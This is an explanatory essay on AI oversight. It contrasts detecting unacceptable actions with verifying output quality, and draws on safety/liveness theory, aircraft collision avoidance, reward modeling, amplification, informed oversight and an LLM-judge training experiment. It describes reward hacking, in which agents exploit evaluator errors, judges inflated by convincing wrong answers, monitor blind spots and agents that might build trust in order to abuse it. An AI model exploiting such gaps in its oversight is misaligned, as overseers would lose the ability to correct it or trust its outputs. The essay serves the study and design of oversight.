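# Detecting harmful AI actions without judging whether outputs are correct

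## Two questions an overseer can ask about an AI's output

AI systems now write software, draft reports, manage files and carry out tasks with many steps. Usually, a person or another program oversees this work before it takes effect. The overseer sees an output, or an action the system is about to take, and either lets it through or stops it. An overseer might be a programmer who reads code before it goes into a product, an editor, or a second program that looks at each command before the computer runs it.

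*Verification* is deciding whether an AI's output is good, or how good it is compared with the alternatives. For example, an overseer might check whether code does its job, a plan is wise, or a proof is right. *Detection* is deciding only whether an action belongs to the *unacceptable set*, which is all the actions the overseer wants stopped whatever their other merits, such as wiping a company's backups or sending its customer records to a stranger. This set can contain accidents as well as attacks.

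The difference matters most when an AI system does work that its overseer cannot fully follow. A person has to understand a ten-thousand-line program to certify that it is correct, but may only have to watch the network connection to make sure that the program sends no data out of the building. Amplification and reward modeling, two families of proposals for training AI systems on human judgment, need an overseer who can verify that outputs are correct. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use AI systems safely even if those systems are trying to cause harm, and they need the overseer only to detect harmful actions.

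### Why detection is the weaker demand

Write *a* for an action, counting an output as an action too, and *U(a)* for its value, all things considered. Excellent work has a high value, useless work has a value near zero, and a disaster has an enormously negative one. Now pick some very low number *c*. The unacceptable set is

*B* = { *a* : *U(a)* < *c* }.

The ability to verify implies the ability to detect, because an overseer who can compute *U(a)* for any action *a* can compare it with *c* to decide whether *a* lies in *B*.

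The reverse does not hold, because someone can know exactly what *B* contains and still have no idea how to rank the things outside it. Suppose *c* is −1,000, and consider a brilliant report worth 100, a mediocre one worth 5 and a subtly mistaken one worth −20. All three lie outside *B*, so a perfect detector gives the same answer for each and can't show which deserves to be published.

Although *B* consists of the actions with very low *U*, an overseer can often recognize them without first working out *U*, because very bad actions often have some obvious feature that has little to do with small differences in value. For example, a bookkeeper can see that a payment emptying the firm's account into an unknown one is bad without having any view on the firm's investment strategy. The feature does not have to match *B* exactly. The overseer can use a larger set that contains *B*, but will then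 stop some acceptable actions too. Where no such feature exists, detection is less demanding than estimating *U* only in theory, because in practice the overseer still has to estimate *U*.

The advantage depends on *c* being fixed and low. An overseer who could answer "is *U(a)* below *c*?" for every possible *c* could slowly verify the output by finding *U(a)* to any precision through repeated halving, asking about 0, then 50, then 25, and so on. As *c* rises, *B* also includes more ordinary mistakes, until it includes every error. If correct outputs have value 1, incorrect ones have value 0, and *c* is between them, *B* is exactly the set of incorrect outputs, so the two questions are the same. For example, an overseer has to know the right doses to catch every wrong one in a list of prescriptions.

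### What the weaker demand buys, and its price

The overseer gains a good deal when the two questions have different answers, because outputs that are wrong but harmless may pass. The detector doesn't need to flag a clumsy paragraph or a slow algorithm, so nobody has to argue at length about whether the paragraph is clumsy.

False alarms also become less serious when the overseer has a *fallback*, a safe thing to do in place of a flagged action, such as doing nothing or asking a person. A detector's *false-alarm rate* is the share of acceptable actions that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through. If an AI system takes 10,000 acceptable actions a day and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, people have to look at 100 of them. This is tedious and costs money, but it does no worse harm if the fallback really is safe.

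Other processes can maintain quality. Users stop using a tool that does poor work, engineers run tests, and developers train the system on how well its past outputs turned out. None of these has to be right every time, as long as the decisions are low-stakes, meaning that no single outcome matters much and only the average over time counts.

The drawback is that the detector has to work on the rare worst case. A reward signal, the score developers use to train a system toward better outputs, can be useful even if it is wrong fairly often, because the errors average out over many examples. A detector can't rely on this averaging. Suppose one action in 100,000 is unacceptable, and an evaluator misjudges one action in 1,000. Over 100,000 actions, the evaluator makes 100 mistakes. If one of them is the single unacceptable action, the evaluator has been right 99.9 percent of the time but has a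 miss rate of 100 percent. High average accuracy is therefore not enough to prevent catastrophes, which are events so bad that they must not happen even once, and avoiding them is a separate learning problem.

The reduction assumed an overseer who computes *U* exactly, which no real overseer does. A person whose estimates of quality are good on average may still be a poor detector if those estimates are wrong when *U* is very low. This problem is hard to notice because unacceptable actions are rare. If one action in 100,000 is unacceptable, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.999 percent of the time.

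### Safety, liveness and what a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists draw a closely related distinction between *safety* and *liveness* properties. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) model a program's run as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of sequences that have it. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad happens, for example that two processes are never in the same critical section of code at the same time. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the program finishes.

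Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run that satisfies *P*. The bad thing has happened by an identifiable moment, and nothing later can undo it. *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run that satisfies *P*. The good thing can still happen after any finite beginning, so no one can identify a moment when the property was violated.

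Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property *P*, let *S* be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let *L* consist of all runs except those that are in *S* but not in *P*. Then the runs in both *S* and *L* are exactly the runs in *P*. *L* is a liveness property because every beginning can be continued into a run in *L*. If a beginning can still grow into a run in *P*, that run is also in *L*. If it can't, none of its continuations are in *S*, so they are all in *L*. For example, total correctness of a program is the intersection of partial correctness (if the program finishes, the answer is right) and termination (the program finishes).

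The distinction between detection and verification only partly matches the one between safety and liveness. Partial correctness is a safety property, because the bad thing it rules out, finishing with a wrong answer, happens at a definite moment. The technical notion of safety therefore includes the extreme case in which every error is unacceptable. Any violation of a safety property becomes final at some point, but a particular overseer may not be able to recognize that point.

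Fifteen years later, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* gave a result more useful to overseers who act while a system is running. It considers mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances, so it must judge each run without comparing it to others. It must also reject any beginning that breaks the rule, even if a later step would have put it right, because the program might stop before taking that step. And it must make every rejection after finitely many steps. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, and they are the only rules such monitors can enforce.

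Schneider's examples show how such a rule can ignore quality entirely. One policy forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it never checks what the message says or whether it is useful. The difficulty is in defining "send", because a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all.

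Another example is a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because a seller who does nothing has broken no rule that the monitor could enforce. Likewise, an AI system that a detector keeps from taking forbidden actions may still do nothing useful.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. A monitor cannot enforce a rule that no user may wait for a resource longer than some fixed number of seconds, because although the violation happens at a definite moment, the monitor cannot stop the clock. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, it becomes enforceable, since halting the program stops the count. Some security policies are also not properties of single runs. Whether a secret has leaked into a program's output depends partly on what the output would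 have been if the secret had been different, which a single run cannot show. In practice, as Schneider notes, monitors deal with leaks by enforcing a stricter rule that implies there is no leak. This is always permissible, since enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but it blocks harmless runs too, and at the extreme it blocks every run. Schneider's theorem covers monitors that can only halt the program; a monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce somewhat more.

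### Ground-collision avoidance in aircraft

Aviation routinely uses detection without verification. Pilots sometimes fly a sound aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious. An automatic ground-collision avoidance system briefly takes control when such a crash is imminent.

Skoog's project slides for an American fighter, *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describe the method roughly as follows. The software uses the aircraft's current state to predict the path it would follow in a recovery, then compares that path with a digital map of the terrain, allowing for the uncertainty in both. At the last moment when a recovery would still work, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system has no information about whether the pilot is on the right route or whether the mission is worth flying.

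Skoog lists the design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot's mission, prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's only purpose, because pilots switch off equipment that bothers them. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) observe that operators of small aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems prone to nuisance alerts. So the claim that a false alarm only creates extra work holds until false alarms lead people to switch the detector off, after which it misses everything.

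The system also does not intervene when its own evidence is doubtful. According to the FAA VAIL Project's plain-language account, *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, it inhibits itself if it cannot confirm the readings of its orientation sensors, because a recovery based on the wrong orientation could fly the aircraft into the ground. Doing nothing is the right default there because a pilot is normally flying competently. For an AI system that might be trying to cause harm, it is better for the overseer to stop an action it cannot interpret than to allow it.

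The quality of the fallback also affects the detector. A fighter can pull up hard, so the system can wait until the aircraft is close to the terrain before acting. Waiting leaves less to guess about, and LeClair and colleagues point out that it keeps nuisance activations down. Slower civilian aircraft climb poorly, and for them the FAA VAIL Project describes a choice of at least three escapes: straight ahead, left and right.

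The system's record seems very good. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and the FAA VAIL Project reports no such accident among F-16s in the more than eight years after installation. Both organizations build this technology, so they are not neutral, but a fighter crashing into a hillside is hard to overlook. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version as of April 2026. Because mountains don't adapt to the detector, this record can't show how well a detector works against something that does.

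### Four test questions

Ground-collision avoidance works because several conditions hold at once, and they need not hold for an AI system. For any proposal to rely on detection, it is worth asking:

1. Can the overseer define the harm without reference to the quality of the work?
2. Does the evidence in front of the checker separate harmful actions from harmless ones?
3. Is there a safe fallback?
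4. Who secures quality?

In the aircraft, the harm is hitting the ground, which can be defined without defining good flying. The predicted path and the terrain map are usually enough evidence that a crash is coming. The fallback is to climb, and the pilot is responsible for flying well.

The two questions are distinct only if harm is defined separately from correctness. If harm can only be defined as "the output is wrong in a way that matters", the overseer must find out what is right before detecting harm, so detection is no easier than judging correctness. The overseer can apply a definition such as "the program writes to a disk outside its own folder" without knowing what the right output is.

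A clear definition is useful only if the checker has evidence of whether it applies. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a preprint on the limits of evaluation, states this formally. If two inputs look the same to an observer, then anything the observer computes from what it perceives, including a monitor's flag, must be the same for both. In symbols, if *P(s)* is what the observer perceives of input *s*, and *P(s)* = *P(s′)*, then *s* and *s′* receive the same verdict, because the verdict is a function of *P(s)*.

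In Mahran's worked example, a judge evaluates solutions to problems. Each solution has valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer from 0 to 9, which makes twenty possible solutions. The judge reads only the final answer, so for this judge the solutions fall into ten groups, each containing one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. No scoring guide based only on the final answer, however long and careful, can distinguish the two solutions in a group.

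If flawed reasoning is what counts as unacceptable, the judge either flags both solutions in a group, which gives a false-alarm rate of 100 percent there, or passes both, which gives a miss rate of 100 percent. Flagging at random does not help, because a judge who flags a share *p* of the cases in a group has a false-alarm rate of *p* and a miss rate of 1 − *p*, which always add up to 1. But if the final answer 7 is what counts as unacceptable, the same judge makes no mistakes. Whether the evidence is enough therefore depends on the unacceptable set, and a judge who cannot grade the work may still see everything needed for detection.

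The remedy is to add an observer who sees something else. In Mahran's example, a second observer who reads only the reasoning can tell valid reasoning from flawed reasoning, and the two observers together can tell all twenty solutions apart. An extra observer helps only if it draws a distinction the others don't, so asking the same judge ten times does not help. Mahran argues that a log the AI system cannot write adds an independent view, while an explanation the system writes in the same text as its answer does not.

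Mahran's groups have sharp boundaries, but a real checker may partly notice a difference. The checker also has to draw the right conclusion from the evidence, so evidence that separates the cases is necessary but not sufficient. For example, a reader can miss a flawed step even when it is on the page.

Stopping is not always a safe fallback. Schneider's monitors halt the program, which is usually fine for a program that reads files and sends messages. An aircraft cannot halt in mid-air, so its fallback had to be a maneuver. An AI system halfway through moving a hospital's records from one database to another is more like the aircraft. If the fallback is to ask a person, someone has to be available who can judge the flagged action better than the detector could.

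Even if the detector works perfectly, the AI system may produce bad work, so someone else has to judge its quality for the arrangement to be useful. This is often easy, because users notice when software crashes. But much work has defects that users don't notice for years. If those defects also do serious damage, they belong in the unacceptable set, and the overseer has to be able to verify that the work is correct.

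## The evaluator that amplification and reward modeling assume

Reward modeling and iterated amplification use human judgment to train AI systems on tasks where no rule determines success, such as writing an insightful report or planning a sensible bus network. Developers can train a chess program without human judgment because the rules of the game determine who won. Both methods need an overseer who can verify the system's work, and the overseer has to know more as the system becomes more capable.

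### Reward modeling

Researchers at the AI company DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, set out reward modeling as a research program in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The method has three parts, which run at the same time:

1. People judge the system's behavior, for example by watching two attempts at a task and choosing the better one.
2. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these judgments.
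3. The system in training, or *agent*, tries things and gets scores from the reward model. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, makes high-scoring behavior more likely in future.

When people choose between pairs, developers commonly assume that the probability of a person preferring output *a* to output *b* is

1 / (1 + e^(*r(b)* − *r(a)*)),

where *r* is the reward model's score. A lead of one point means that people prefer *a* 73 percent of the time, and a lead of three points means 95 percent. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the choices people actually made. The result is a ranking of outputs by quality, so the reward model is an attempt to automate verification.

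The reward model saves much human time. An agent can need weeks of play to learn a single Atari video game, and nobody could comment on every move. People also don't need to know how to do the task, because they only judge the result and the learning algorithm works out which earlier steps contributed to it. In principle, the agent can become better at the task than the people who trained it.

This works only if judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume this for many of the tasks that matter, and they support it with an example from complexity theory. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

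They also make an exception for yes-or-no questions. Writing "yes" in reply to "will this bridge hold?" takes no effort, but checking the reply means answering the question again. They think the assumption holds again if the agent has to explain its answer, because checking an explanation is usually easier than finding one. That seems right for a mathematical proof, but is less clear for engineering or policy, where a convincing explanation can leave out a crucial fact. Even in the round-trip example, if the agent reports that no such trip exists, nobody knows a quick way to check this in general.

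### Recursive reward modeling

People can't judge the results of some tasks on their own. Leike and colleagues mention machine code, which is too technical for most people to read, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, whose effects appear late. For such tasks, they propose *recursive* reward modeling. People first train an agent *A*₁ on tasks they can judge alone. *A*₁ then helps them judge the work of *A*₂, *A*₂ helps them judge the work of *A*₃, and so on.

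One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. To rate a novel unaided, a person would have to read all of it, and training needs many ratings. So helper agents summarize the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose, and the person rates the novel using their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. Most educated people could do them, so people can train the helpers by ordinary reward modeling.

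The person now depends on the helpers to cover everything that matters. If no helper checks whether the ending makes sense, a good ending and an absurd one get the same score, and training may push the agent toward either. Leike and colleagues suggest having another agent look for omissions in the list of checks. They leave open whether small mistakes by the helpers grow into larger ones in later agents, and they don't claim that the plan is sure to succeed. If the mistakes stay bounded, the argument that the final agent is aligned, meaning that it does what its users intend, works like mathematical induction. People can judge *A*₁ well, and each aligned agent helps them judge the next one well enough.

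### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, start from a similar idea. They let a human expert *H* work with several copies of the current model *X*, and they treat this team as a stronger overseer. Given a question *Q*, the team works as follows:

1. The expert thinks of a smaller question that would help with *Q*.
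2. A copy of *X* answers it.
3. After a fixed number of such rounds, the expert uses the answers to write an answer *A* to *Q*.
4. *X* trains on the pair (*Q*, *A*), so that it learns to give in one step the answer that the team reached in many.

At first *X* answers at random and can't help the expert, so it starts by learning to answer the questions that the expert can answer alone. The expert can then use *X* for parts of slightly harder questions, and *X* learns to answer those too. As this repeats, the expert and *X* together can answer slightly harder questions than *X* can alone. If the expert splits each question into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the final answer draws on 3¹⁰ = 59,049 small questions, far more than one person could work through.

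Suppose an expert has to decide which of two public transit designs is better. The expert might ask which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. To judge usefulness, the expert might ask which groups of passengers each design serves and how often the service would fail. Someone still has to decide how to weigh convenience against money. The method has no outside measure of a good answer, so *X* has to learn these value judgments from how the expert combines the answers to the smaller questions.

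Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five small problems with exact answers. In one, the model is given a rule that sends each of 64 items to another item, and must output where an item ends up after the rule is applied some number of times. To find where an item lands after 2*k* applications, the expert asks where it lands after *k*, then asks where the resulting item lands after *k* more. The other problems included finding distances in a network and evaluating a chain of assignments.

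The models learned all five problems, at worst modestly more slowly than models trained directly on the correct answers. Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, but it consulted the expert only 6,000 to 24,000 times per problem, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples.

However, the "expert" in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm. The experiments therefore show that the loop can run stably without access to correct answers, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show whether people can split up real tasks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes some discouraging evidence on that question, from a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their ratings of single steps varied widely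 and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How training finds the evaluator's gaps

Write *U(a)* for the true value of an output, as before, and suppose the evaluator gives it the score

*R(a)* = *U(a)* + *e(a)*,

where *e(a)* is the evaluator's error. The agent trains on *R*, so it learns to prefer output *a′* to output *a* whenever *R(a′)* is larger than *R(a)*, which is the same as

*e(a′)* − *e(a)* > *U(a)* − *U(a′)*.

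The worse of two outputs gets the higher score if the evaluator overrates it by more than the difference in their true worth. Suppose an honest report is worth 10 and the evaluator scores it at 10. A second report is worth 4, but it contains an invented statistic that the evaluator can't check and finds impressive, so it scores 12. Training then favors the second report. The agent doesn't have to intend any deception, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well. The more outputs the agent tries, the more likely it is to find one with a large *e*.

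Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which this happened. The experimenters trained a reward model, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch on its scores. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game plummeted.

The form of amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested is somewhat less exposed. The model imitates the team's answers instead of searching for whatever scores highest, so it can pick up the team's mistakes, but training doesn't push the model to make them larger. But they expect many important applications to involve learning a reward function from the team and training the model to maximize it, and the inequality applies again there.

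Some evaluation errors do no harm because the agent can't exploit them. Suppose an agent recommends a planting date, and neither the agent nor the evaluator can tell whether there will be a late frost. The evaluator's score may be badly wrong, but the agent can't favor the recommendations that score too high, because it doesn't know which ones they are. Such errors average out over many decisions. But if the agent has learned to predict frost and the evaluator hasn't, the agent can learn to recommend dates that look better to the evaluator than they are.

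### Informed oversight

Christiano's *informed oversight* problem is how to give the overseer enough knowledge to prevent this. An informed overseer can work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. The overseer doesn't have to know the action's true value, which may depend on unknowns such as next year's weather.

Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry on a site that explained ideas in AI alignment, gives a more formal version. An agent *B* with utility function *U* oversees a weaker agent *A*, which takes an action *y* and receives the reward *B(y)*. If *B(y)* is what the entry calls an efficient estimate of *U(y)* relative to *A*, then from *A*'s point of view, maximizing the reward is the same as maximizing *U*. One way to write this condition is

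E*ᴬ*[*B(y)*] = E*ᴬ*[*U(y)*] for every action *y*,

where E*ᴬ* is the expected value given everything *A* knows. So *A* must be unable to predict whether the overseer will rate an action too high or too low.

Arbital notes that this condition is difficult to meet even for an overseer who is smarter than the agent. The agent may know something about how it produced the output that the output doesn't show, such as whether it copied an essay. It may also have learned patterns from its training data that the overseer never noticed. In Christiano's example, an agent defends a computer system, and the system's owner gives it a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. The owner may see everything the agent sees and still not understand what the agent understands about it, in which case the reward depends only on how things look to the owner.

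In online discussions, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano why this would be a problem in amplification, where the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. Christiano agreed that the overseer has these advantages, but replied that nothing guarantees its explicit reasoning will capture everything the agent learned in training. Dai also suggested that the overseer could give low ratings to actions it doesn't understand and ask the agent to explain them. Christiano answered that every action has some consequences the overseer understands and others it doesn't, so there is no clear class of understood actions to accept. He also doubted that rewarding an agent for convincing its overseer would make it act well.

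Dai then asked whether the overseer has to understand the model completely or only make sure that it isn't doing anything malign, which might be much easier. Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand what knowledge the model contains, whether or not it relates to malign behavior, but that this is still less than understanding everything the model does. He gave linear regression, the standard method of fitting a straight line to data, as an example. A fitted line probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, yet fitting one is much easier than designing the same model by hand.

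Christiano's answer makes sense for an overseer whose ratings train the agent, because even an agent with no bad intentions will drift toward work that merely looks good if the ratings reward it. Dai's weaker demand is closer to what detection requires, since an overseer who only stops harmful actions needs fewer facts, just those that determine whether an action is unacceptable. These can still be hard to get. For example, the agent may know that a file is the only copy of a company's accounts, while the command to delete it looks routine to the overseer.

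A good track record can replace some of this understanding. If a mathematician's hunches about theorems keep turning out correct, we can reasonably rely on the next one without knowing where it came from. But some hunches may concern matters that nobody can check. The track record is then equally consistent with the hunches always being right and with their being right only where someone can check them. Christiano thinks the overseer needs to know where the hunches come from in such cases, especially if their source might be earning trust in order to abuse it later.

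### An experiment with judges that lack the answer

Developers increasingly use language models to judge outputs, often without giving them a correct answer for comparison. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a preprint from July, tested what happens when a model trains on such judgments. A Qwen3 model answered grade-school math problems, and the same model judged whether each answer was right. Zhou then trained it on pairs of its own answers, one accepted by the judge and one rejected, to make answers like the accepted ones more likely. Zhou also compared the answers with the correct ones, which neither the judge nor the training used. To leave plenty of room for error, Zhou kept the model from reasoning step by step, which held its accuracy to about 20 percent.

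On the full test set of 1,319 problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while the share that were correct went from 21 to 20 percent. When Zhou rewarded the model for matching the correct answer instead, the gap between acceptance and accuracy barely changed and accuracy rose by about three points, so training on the judge's verdicts seems to have caused the inflation. In a repetition with Gemma, a model from another family, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

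Let *c* be the share of answers that are correct, *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and *m* the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a share *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f* of all answers, so its verdicts exceed the truth by

(1 − *c*)*f* − *cm*.

If a model is right 20 percent of the time and the judge accepts every correct answer and 90 percent of the wrong ones, the gap is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percentage points. The gap cannot exceed 1 − *c*, because only wrong answers can add to it. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 76 to 88 percent and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks near the limit of what a model can do.

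Neither a larger judge nor a panel of judges solved the problem. A larger Qwen3 model still accepted 77 percent of the wrong answers after training. A panel of three models from different families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 65 percent on average across three runs. Zhou suggests that the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so they make the same mistakes. As the example of the judge who reads only final answers showed, an extra observer helps only if it distinguishes cases that the others don't.

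Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given did help. The table gives the share of wrong answers that the Qwen3 judge accepted after training.

| What the judge did | Wrong answers accepted | Problems in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the answer it saw | 91% | 1,319 |
| Followed an instruction to recompute, and to reject if unsure | 72% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, then compared | 1.2% | 128 |
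| Solved the problem without seeing the answer, then compared | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The judge could solve 93 percent of these problems itself, so it had the knowledge to catch the errors. Seeing an answer first seems to have biased its own calculation toward that answer. If the judge works independently and accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its rate of accepting wrong answers is then at most its own error rate, here 7 percent. The actual rate was lower because two solvers who both make mistakes often reach different wrong answers.

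Zhou also used the judge that solves each problem without seeing the model's answer to provide the training reward. The model's math accuracy stayed about the same, even though the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

This remedy depends on the judge being able to do the task. In a test where the judge picked from 16 candidate programs for each programming problem, writing its own solution first reduced the gap for a larger judge from 38 to 23 points. It increased the gap for the smallest judge from 59 to 64 points, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. The remedy also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out essays and transit plans. And it gives up the premise that evaluating an answer is easier than producing one, because the judge's ability to evaluate came from its ability to produce the answer. Recursive reward modeling is meant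 for tasks where the person can't produce the answer.

### Where scalable oversight stands in late 2026

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their overseers. Amplification, recursive reward modeling and *debate* are attempts to solve it. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge. According to the review by Zhang and colleagues, judges do better after a debate than after questioning a single model that has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. But in one fact-checking study, explanations from a language model made people faster and also led them to accept convincing but wrong answers.

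Zhang and colleagues propose a way for a person to accept a model's claim without knowing everything the model knows. The person makes a series of small checks, each with a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies. For example, a conference schedule has to meet *J* requirements, and an organizer checks one of them at random. If the schedule fails any requirement, the check has at least a 1/*J* chance of finding a failure. With enough random checks, a bad schedule is unlikely to pass.

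More checks give a tired person more chances to make a mistake. If someone carries out each check correctly 98 percent of the time and rejects the schedule after any failed check, a perfect schedule is guaranteed only about a 36 percent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of passing 50 checks. The method applies only to claims that are definitely true or false, so it can't rank two decent reports. Zhang and colleagues have so far run it only with language models in both roles. The accepted answers were more accurate than the rest with some tasks and pairs of models but not others.

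In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026), Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield credit the field with progress in limited scenarios but say that no one has documented a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. They argue for a different safeguard, regular oral examinations of researchers on their AI-written work. Laboratories don't publish everything they do, so some may be using scalable oversight protocols privately. Zhou notes that training on a model's own evaluations, by contrast, has become a central way of improving language models, so developers have adopted the automated judge much more visibly than the procedures for keeping it informed.

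Bodkin and colleagues also think overseers will run out of time before they run out of expertise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Being able to understand an output doesn't make overseers better informed about it if they don't read it.

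### The informed evaluator and the detector compared

| | Informed evaluator | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it must know | Everything the agent knows that bears on how good the output is | The facts that decide whether the action is in the unacceptable set |
| What it outputs | A score or a ranking | A flag or no flag |
| What an error costs | Little if the agent can't predict it, a great deal if training can find it | Serious harm for a miss, a use of the fallback for a false alarm |
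| Whether the output can serve as a training reward | Yes, that is its purpose | Only as a penalty alongside some other measure of quality |

A flag is a poor reward on its own because a good report, a bad report and no report all get the same result. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent could, in theory, learn perfectly well from a two-valued reward if it received the reward only when its whole behavior belonged to the set of aligned behaviors. But deciding what belongs to that set requires judging nearly everything a user cares about. A detector needs less knowledge because it permits a much larger set of behaviors, including doing nothing.

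A detector can still supply a penalty. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes this for forbidden actions that the overseer rarely recognizes. Suppose the agent gains *g* from a forbidden action and the detector catches such actions with probability *p*. If the penalty for getting caught is *k*/*p*, the expected result is

*g* − *p* × (*k*/*p*) = *g* − *k*,

which is negative whenever *k* is greater than *g*, however small *p* is. An agent that understood this would avoid the action even if the detector caught only one case in a thousand.

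The calculation assumes that the agent already knows about the penalty. An agent that learns by trial and error has to receive the penalty in training, and if *p* is 1/1,000, it would take the forbidden action about a thousand times before being penalized once. False alarms also incur the penalty, so if the detector flags acceptable actions with probability *q*, each of them loses *qk*/*p* on average. When *q* equals *p*, acceptable and forbidden actions lose the same amount, and the penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer the acceptable ones. A detector that catches one forbidden action in a thousand therefore needs a false-alarm rate well below one in a thousand to be useful in training.

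## Christiano's split between catastrophes and everyday quality

Paul Christiano's work on amplification and informed oversight requires a lot from the overseer. In 2016 he also described a problem, *learning with catastrophes*, in which the overseer says only whether an AI system has done something that must never happen. A separate reward measures how well the system does everything else. He later described a companion problem in which no single decision can do much damage. In *Low stakes alignment*, he suggests that the two problems together roughly make up the whole AI alignment problem.

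### Learning with catastrophes

An AI agent goes through a series of *episodes*, such as car journeys. Each episode produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a *transcript*, which is the full record of what the agent observed and did. Christiano's example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

During training, the developers can show any transcript to an *oracle*, such as a quality-assurance analyst, who says whether it is catastrophic. The oracle doesn't rate the quality of the driving, so a smooth journey and a jerky one get the same answer. The oracle can also judge invented journeys, so training can start before the car has been on a road. Once the agent is driving, it can't consult the oracle, because there isn't time to ask an analyst about each turn of the wheel.

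Two numbers measure the agent's performance: the probability that it causes a catastrophe, and the total reward it earns if it doesn't. Because the numbers are separate, driving smoothly can't make up for killing a pedestrian. The agent should earn about as much reward as the best policy (rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The detectors discussed so far stop an action just before it takes effect. Christiano's oracle acts earlier, by shaping what the agent learns. The oracle can therefore be slow, and the agent needs no fallback, but nothing stops the agent if it makes a catastrophic decision after deployment.

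Even a very small risk adds up over many decisions. If each decision has a 99.99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions safely is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) presents a more recent model in which the learner tries to maximize the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Unlike Christiano's agent, this learner can ask a mentor what to do while it is acting. It can also assume that an action the mentor called safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The aim is for the learner to avoid catastrophe nearly as reliably as the mentor would.

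### The hardening procedure

Training an agent to avoid catastrophes is simple if the developers can consult the oracle as often as they like. Before each episode, they "harden" the agent as follows:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
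3. If it finds none, begin the real episode.

Real rewards are never below 0, so a reward of −1 teaches the agent that a catastrophe is worse than any other result. The procedure eventually ends if the agent is a competent learner, because the time it takes to learn a catastrophe-free policy limits the number of corrections. The procedure also doesn't require future journeys to resemble past ones, since the agent has already faced every possible journey.

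The difficulty is the search in step 1. Suppose the agent can observe one of ten things at each step and an episode has 20 steps. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations, and a computer that checked a million per second would need about three million years. Each extra step multiplies the time by ten, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A real camera can also produce far more than ten different images.

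*Adversarial training* replaces the full search with a second model, the adversary, which acts as the environment and tries to lead the agent into a catastrophe. The adversary gets +1 when it succeeds and −1 when it fails. If it succeeds in any of *N* practice games, the developers add that transcript to the agent's training data and restart the count. After *N* games without a catastrophe, the agent moves on to a real episode.

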